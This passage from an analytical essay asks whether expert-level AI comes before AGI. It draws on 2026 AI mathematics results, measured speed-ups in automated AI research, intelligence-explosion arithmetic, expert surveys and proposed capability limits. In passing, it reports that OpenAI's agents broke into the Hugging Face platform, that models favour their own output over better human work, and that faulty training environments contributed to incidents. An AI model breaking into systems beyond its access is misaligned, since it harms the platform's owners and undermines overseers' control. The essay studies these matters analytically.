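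| Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP (November) | Internal research model of Claude | Helped with the presentation |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) does not specify whether the model is general-purpose, but there are several signs that it is. OpenAI reports unprecedented results on its benchmarks "including mathematics", so it evidently tested the model on other things too. The agents also read a stored copy of the internet and wrote code. OpenAI presents the result as a guide to what people should expect from its upcoming models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October manuscripts to the same model.

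Anthropic called the research model that sped up the protein programs "general-purpose". The company describes the model used for VP ≠ VNP only as an internal research model of Claude, which could be equally broad. All these systems were probably broad models with a lot of training in reasoning, but outsiders can't tell how much of that training was mathematical.

Researchers also made progress with specialised methods. Forkast reports that Anima Anandkumar's team at Caltech released a solution for fluids without viscosity on 7 September. The team used a physics-informed neural network, which learns to produce outputs that satisfy the equations of physics. OpenAI had listed a similar question about such fluids among its "easier" problems.

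### How much people guided the mathematics

The Navier–Stokes problem was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations stop making sense. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. In their solution, a whirlpool spirals inwards and stretches, getting thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

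OpenAI describes the work in enough detail to separate what the staff did from what the agents did:

1. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, the famous set for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and on some others. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids with no viscosity and no outside force, in around 50 hours.
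3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the new result.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it.

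The staff acted like a laboratory director who assigns people to projects and tells each team what the others have found. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the staff supplied mathematical ideas, although deciding what to work on is part of research. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem alone, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the cost was in the "millions of dollars".

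OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been using AI to study related equations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. The rumour itself may have helped, because it is easier to justify spending millions on a problem that someone else seems to have solved.

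The October release is better evidence of what the model can do alone. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, from an initial list of about 4,000 problems, or roughly one family for every eleven problems. The model mostly failed, but no mathematician has ever had 372 such successes in a few weeks. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

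Large sums were not always necessary. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten of the August solutions would cost about $2,000 in computing at the prices customers pay for an earlier model.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous of the problems, but people contributed more to the work on it than to the work on the others. In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that the staff member had no mathematical training and that Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. The attempt failed but produced a partial result, which Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains. The hypothesis says that certain points, the zeros of a particular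 function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards a setting where two ideas could be combined. Alpöge says Claude made a vital suggestion near the end. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. Because an expert steered the search, the proof is weaker evidence than the October manuscripts of what a machine can do alone.

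The proofs of VP ≠ VNP needed less help. The problem is about which calculations have shortcuts. Take a square table of numbers with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Its determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. Its permanent uses a plus sign instead, which gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a table with 20 rows, either one written out in full has about 2.4 billion billion products. Gil (2026) explains in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that there are fast methods for the determinant, and that the new result means nobody will find one for the permanent that uses only a manageable number of additions and multiplications.

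*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, and that a Cambridge researcher said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

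### What the same generation of models did badly

The public models of November 2026 were much less impressive at ordinary research work. For "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

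The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These faults affect Lean proofs much less, because the proof-checker rejects a bad first attempt and the problem determines the key finding.

These were not the unreleased models that solved Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP, so the comparison is inexact. It is closer for the ten August results, which came from an internal version of Astra, and a later version of Astra still fell well short of Epoch AI's standard. However, that standard reflects what a research group expects of its staff, which is different from the 90th percentile of people with the relevant skill. Some competent analysts would presumably fall short of it too.

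ARC-AGI-3 tests something much more basic, and knowing a lot of chemistry doesn't help with it. A system has to work out unfamiliar environments that are rather like simple video games. One might be a grid with a blue square, some grey walls and a yellow ring. The player tries the controls and finds that the square moves but stops at walls. Touching the ring opens a gap on the far side, which suggests that the aim is to get through it.

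"ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that when the test was released, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). His "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up.

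OpenAI's unit-distance proof came in May, only two months after the best models had failed almost completely at puzzles that people could solve. The model that found the proof was newer than those tested in March and might have done better on the puzzles, but it would have needed an enormous improvement to match an ordinary person.

### What the cases refute

If AlphaFold is an HLCAI, then HLCAI and AGI are distinct, and HLCAI does not need AGI. Whether it qualifies depends on whether high-level cognition is a matter of what a system produces or of how the system produces it.

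People who judge by output can point out that outsiders can check only finished work. Biologists used to need laborious experiments to find a protein's structure, and a person who could work out 200 million structures by thought alone would be the most celebrated biochemist in history. It seems arbitrary to deny a machine the same credit because it used a different method.

X-ray crystallography also produces protein structures, but that does not make an X-ray machine a scientist. Like the machine, AlphaFold does not decide what to ask or what would count against its answer. However, AlphaFold infers the shape of a protein that nobody has measured, whereas an X-ray machine measures the protein itself. This difference counts in AlphaFold's favor because inference is at least part of reasoning.

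AlphaFold is a borderline case under the working definition, which looks at finished work, because it does only one step of a structural biologist's job. Adam carried out the whole research cycle, so it satisfies people who judge by process, even though it had no breadth. However, its yeast experiments probably would not have put it in the top tenth of geneticists.

The mathematical models qualify as HLCAI however one judges them. They tried strategies, abandoned the ones that failed, and produced proofs that experts had sought for decades. But they are also broad, so they count against the claim that HLCAI needs AGI only if they were not AGIs themselves. Epoch AI's findings are weak evidence on this question under Legg's definition of minimal AGI, because most people would fail Epoch AI's tasks too. Failure on simple puzzles is much stronger evidence that a model is not an AGI. By November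 the gap on such puzzles had nearly closed, so May's unit-distance proof may be a clearer counterexample than the more famous proofs that followed.

Nearly all the best mathematics of 2026 apparently came from broadly trained models. This fits a weaker version of the claim, that models with breadth well short of AGI may be the practical route to original research, at least in subjects that people have written a lot about. Protein folding remains an exception.

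None of these cases is evidence for or against the claim that every AGI must be able to do expert intellectual work. Refuting that claim would require building a machine as versatile as an ordinary adult and no better at research, and developers are making little effort to build one.

The claim that nobody can build an AGI without first having a separate HLCAI has become harder to test. An AGI whose builders had no such system would disprove it. Under a strict definition of AGI, no leading laboratory can now provide that counterexample, because they all have models that do expert mathematics or programming. Researchers can still find out how much the builders rely on those models, and whether they could build an AGI without them.

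## AI that does AI research as a step towards AGI

AI research is a kind of expert work that produces better AI. A system that could do it as well as a good researcher would be an HLCAI, even if it were bad at tax law and couldn't follow the plot of a film. If it sped up AI research, later systems would arrive sooner, and some of them might have the abilities it lacked. This is probably the best argument for expecting HLCAI before AGI, because it explains how HLCAI could help produce AGI.

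### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

The mathematician I. J. Good published the original version of this idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

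Good's machine is already well beyond AGI when the explosion starts, so his 1965 argument gives no reason to expect HLCAI first. Recent versions of the argument start from a system that only has to be good at AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether automating that research could set off a runaway feedback loop. In "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a fictional company's AI systems take over its coding, then its research, and soon become superhuman at nearly everything.

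The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, defines its milestones by whether a company would rather give up human workers or AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider an Automated Coder to exist once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a Superhuman AI Researcher in roughly the same way, as a system that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Both definitions concern jobs in one industry, so neither requires a system that can do unrelated work, such as teaching fractions to a nine-year-old.

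The route to AGI then goes roughly like this:

1. AI takes over the writing of code.
2. AI runs experiments and interprets the results.
3. AI chooses which questions are worth investigating.
4. Research speeds up, so better training methods and model designs arrive sooner.
5. Those methods produce systems with fewer gaps in their abilities, until one of them is an AGI.

### Where the steps could fail

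When AI speeds up only one part of a job, the other parts limit how much more gets done. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 2 hours instead of 20 and the week's work takes 22 hours, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the output. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and The Decoder reports that it already applies at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck.

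Experiments are harder to speed up than coding because they need more computing power. An AI might think of a hundred improvements in an afternoon, but the laboratory has to train models to find out which work. Small trial runs use little computing power but can mislead, since some methods help much only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a design called mixture of experts makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much computation four times as efficient. A laboratory whose computing power had stopped growing would miss such gains. Davidson guesses that the effect on the feedback loop is small, but wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

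Choosing what to work on may be the hardest step to automate, because nobody can quickly tell a good choice from a bad one. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) separates two kinds of judgement. Researchers have to predict whether an improvement in a small experiment will survive in a large one, and AI can practise this because the large run eventually shows whether the prediction was right. They also have to judge whether better test scores mean a system is more useful in the real world, which is much harder to measure. If ronbodkin's model assumes that both kinds of judgement improve equally fast, AI overtakes top human experts in June 2027. If it assumes that judgement about real-world value improves at a sixth of that speed, this happens only 20 months later, in February 2029.

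Broader systems may also need information from outside computing. ronbodkin quotes the writer Tom Reed's argument that, in most fields other than coding, the relevant data will appear only as people use AI throughout the economy. Even an AI that excels at machine learning can't deduce from it how nurses on a particular ward hand over their patients, or what a new drug does to elderly people's kidneys. But some of the gaps between current models and AGI don't come from a lack of outside data. Poor long-term memory, for example, looks like a design problem that an AI researcher could work on without such data. A shortage of outside data would therefore be a bigger obstacle to an AGI that must match experts in every profession than to one that only has to meet Legg's minimal standard.

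People can also interrupt the process on purpose. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

### When progress feeds on itself

Whether AI research would speed up without limit depends on a race between two quantities. Better AI makes research faster, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and measure progress in doublings of software efficiency, each of which lets the same chips do twice as much. Then

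time for next doubling = time for last doubling × growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research speed

Progress accelerates if research speed grows by more than the difficulty does, and fades if it grows by less.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. After a doubling, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If labour is all that matters, research goes twice as fast, and the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. But if computing power for experiments matters as much as labour, doubling the labour alone speeds up research only by a factor of the square root of 2 (about 1.41), so the next doubling takes about 12.7 months.

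| Doubling | Only labour matters | Labour and computing power matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| **Total** | **37 months** | **68 months** |

When only labour matters, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. Infinitely many doublings in four years is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop them, but a great deal could happen first. With the limit on computing power, progress continues but keeps slowing.

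Eth and Davidson express the same condition as the returns to software research, the number of times software doubles when the research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above one. They are about 1.7 in the middle column and 0.85 in the right-hand column. Both columns use the same assumption about difficulty, so changing the assumption about experiments is enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown.

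The model measures only efficiency. A system could become a thousand times cheaper to run and still be bad at the same things, so the last step of the argument, that faster research leads to broader abilities, needs separate support.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that the company has met the goal. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

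By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every working day of human labour, though a day of agent effort may be worth much less than a day of human labour. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

The kinds of work researchers delegated are more informative about the five steps. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they also did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. This order matches the usual account, in which AI takes over coding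 first and choosing the research direction last.

OpenAI followed this up in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The figure had been 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

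These percentages depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate understates the improvement. If they keep the hardest problems for themselves, it exaggerates how much research AI can do. In the September analysis, OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out the unclear cases.

Human help seems to explain the gap between an intern that can handle tasks of several days and agents that fail most tasks of two to four hours. The 46% figure includes only work that agents finished unaided, while the definition of an intern allows for human direction. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

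In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which may be biased in Claude's favor because, as Epoch AI found, models tend to prefer their own output. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year, but a few months of data is weak evidence for such a forecast.

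An earlier experiment at Anthropic tested judgement more directly, by checking whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Picking the next step in someone else's project is easier than deciding which project to start, but much of research consists of choosing next steps.

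### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Companies have reasons to exaggerate how fast they are moving, and sometimes to play it down, so outside estimates are valuable. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published one in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers.

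METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
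| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life".

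Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers. Progress on those could double while progress on judgement or breadth hardly changed.

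Better measurements will be hard to get. METR (2026) found in February that its randomised trials of AI assistance were becoming unreliable because software developers were opting out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

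The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the doubling in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no such jump until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

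This explanation fits the public scores well, including the smaller speed-up when METR counted all developers. It is also consistent with METR's view that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It differs from METR's view on why progress is still so fast in late 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. METR's judgement deserves some weight because its staff saw that evidence, but I would not treat the 80% as a measurement.

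### What a doubling would imply

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates the size of that speedup. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through more training computation and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computation still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also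 uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of this kind to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This differs from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the doubling, most of the calculation no longer holds.

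METR's estimate surprised professional AI forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario and now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress down.

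*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more cautious about what happens after that. The doubling is evidence against the most extreme view about computing power, that extra research labour barely helps unless the supply of chips grows faster too. It doesn't test the milder view that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times its present pace. METR saw no serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The evidence therefore makes a runaway loop more likely, but it doesn't show which column of the table is closer to the truth, and Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible.

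### Whether the automated researcher would already be an AGI

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still deny that HLCAI comes first. To replace every human researcher, a system must handle all six phases of research on Epoch AI's list. It has to predict what users will want in a year, remember why an approach failed months ago, notice when a good score came from cheating, and explain to managers why they should spend so much on one training run rather than another. A system that can do all this has most of the abilities Hendrycks and colleagues require of an AGI, and those it lacks, such as keeping a beat, may be easy to add. In that case, AI research would be one of the last jobs to be automated, and full automation and AGI would arrive together.

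This objection has some force against the idea of an AI that is brilliant at AI research but can do nothing else. The laboratories aren't building that kind of system, though. Claude and OpenAI's models are already broad, and the same model can fix a training run and discuss a divorce settlement. ronbodkin's assumption that judgement about real-world value improves slowly also supports the sceptic's case, since it means research won't be completely automated until late.

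On the other hand, AI research suits machines unusually well. Nearly all of it happens on computers, its methods are recorded in papers and code, and most experiments produce a numerical result. A system could master it and still be unable to follow a long meeting and tell who was annoyed with whom. Hendrycks and colleagues seem right not to predict whether such a system or AGI will come first.

The sceptic's argument also applies only to complete automation. If METR is right, AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic while people still set the direction and do the most important parts of training. Partial automation can therefore bring AGI closer, even if full automation of AI research and AGI arrive at about the same time.

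### Whether anyone could build an AGI without it

Systems that do expert AI research will probably come before AGI in the stricter senses of the term, and by some readings they already exist. Coming first doesn't make them necessary, and METR's own baseline is evidence that AGI doesn't require them. Between March 2024 and October 2025, Anthropic's models improved steadily with far less help from AI. If AI has doubled the pace, the same progress would still happen without it, but would take twice as long.

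The delay could become very long, though, because ideas get harder to find. The earlier assumption was that each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If AGI is ten doublings away, a human staff of constant size that managed the first doubling in a year would need 38 years for the tenth and about 113 years for all ten. Laboratories that increased their research effort by half every year would finish in ten years, but by the end they would need 38 times their initial effort. AI researchers with no limit on computing power would take less than four years.

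Thirty-eight times the effort would be expensive but perhaps possible for a few rich countries. If AGI were twenty doublings away, the last doubling would need more than 2,000 times the effort of the first, and there might not be enough talented people in the world to do it. AI research by AI would then be a prerequisite for AGI in practice, though not in principle. The best argument for the prerequisite claim would therefore be that AGI still needs a very large amount of research, however quickly AI might do it.

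## How surveys, contracts and rules use the categories

Researchers haven't agreed on what AGI is, but pollsters already ask experts when it will arrive, companies make payments depend on it, and lawmakers draft laws against it. In each case, someone has to decide what counts as AGI.

### Two survey questions seventy years apart

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times using two descriptions of machines that surpass people at work. The first, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, "full automation of labour", exists when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For the second, the researchers tell respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted, and to ignore parts of a job where being human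 is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member.

In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which could do every task, and for full automation of occupations were about 70 years apart. The dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2047 as the median date for an even chance of HLMI, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an even chance of full automation by 2116. The survey had 2,778 participants, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), and 774 of them answered the question about full automation.

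The lead-up to the survey's second question may explain part of the gap. Respondents first estimated when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery is likely to give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

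The same pattern appeared in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey answered by 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted. On average, they gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years, or by about 2138, much later than their date for HLMI. The date for full automation moved to 2164 in the 2022 survey and to 2116 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, which may explain the 48-year drop. That drop was still smaller than the gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation.

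The definition of HLMI covers "every task", including physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so AGI by those definitions could exist long before HLMI. Even so, people often quote the HLMI date as a forecast for AGI.

A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set a lower standard. It asked most respondents when machines would "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks came from O\*NET, a published database of occupations. Because of the word "collectively", a thousand specialised programs could meet this standard without any one of them being general.

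Newer surveys also ask about particular achievements. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave a likelihood of 81% and another quarter only 30%. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following year. These answers can't show whether experts now expect HLMI sooner, because they concern expert work in one field. But it was easy to tell when AI had solved the problem, and it is unlikely to be easy to tell when HLMI has been achieved.

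### The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires an AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", leaves open what "most" means and who decides. This became awkward once a commercial agreement depended on the answer. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the term through the successive agreements:

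- **2019.** OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. For years afterwards, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.
- **2023.** An undisclosed agreement, which *The Information* reported in December 2024, counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
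- **October 2025.** An independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until then, and OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to models and products to 2032, including models built after AGI.
- **April 2026.** Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

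The $100 billion test replaced a question about intelligence with one about money. Because it concerned what the systems were able to earn, rather than what they had earned, the company's accounts alone could not show whether it had been met. Without the panel, OpenAI would have been judging a question in which it had a large financial interest.

OpenAI (2026) describes its payments under the present terms as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and *The Verge* came to the same conclusion. The companies have not said so explicitly, but the announcement never mentions AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that in his personal view AGI had arrived, but this apparently did not change what either company owed the other.

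### Limits for one field at a time

Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds that don't require anyone to define AGI. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons, with the lower covering known kinds of weapon and the higher covering new kinds. Anthropic's "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. Mowshowitz's "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports that Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the higher threshold.

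Another threshold, for AI research, is met if AI has greatly sped up progress in AI or if the company expects it to. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold based on its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

These are limits on HLCAI, since each concerns expert work in a particular field. A company can test for them with tasks from that field, and a model's poor memory or difficulty with images matters only if it affects the result. But someone has to think of the dangerous field beforehand. The AI-research threshold partly makes up for this, because a system that speeds up AI research could lead to new abilities in fields nobody had listed.

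### A limit on general capability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed much broader limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

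Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, then

loss = −ln(p)

The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.3 when p is one tenth. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit would be a loss that laboratories agreed not to go below.

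OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, prediction is a good guide to general ability. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but not knowing what they will be. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

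A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power because it would also cover gains from using computation more efficiently, if those gains improved prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

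On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability.

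| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond. They could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

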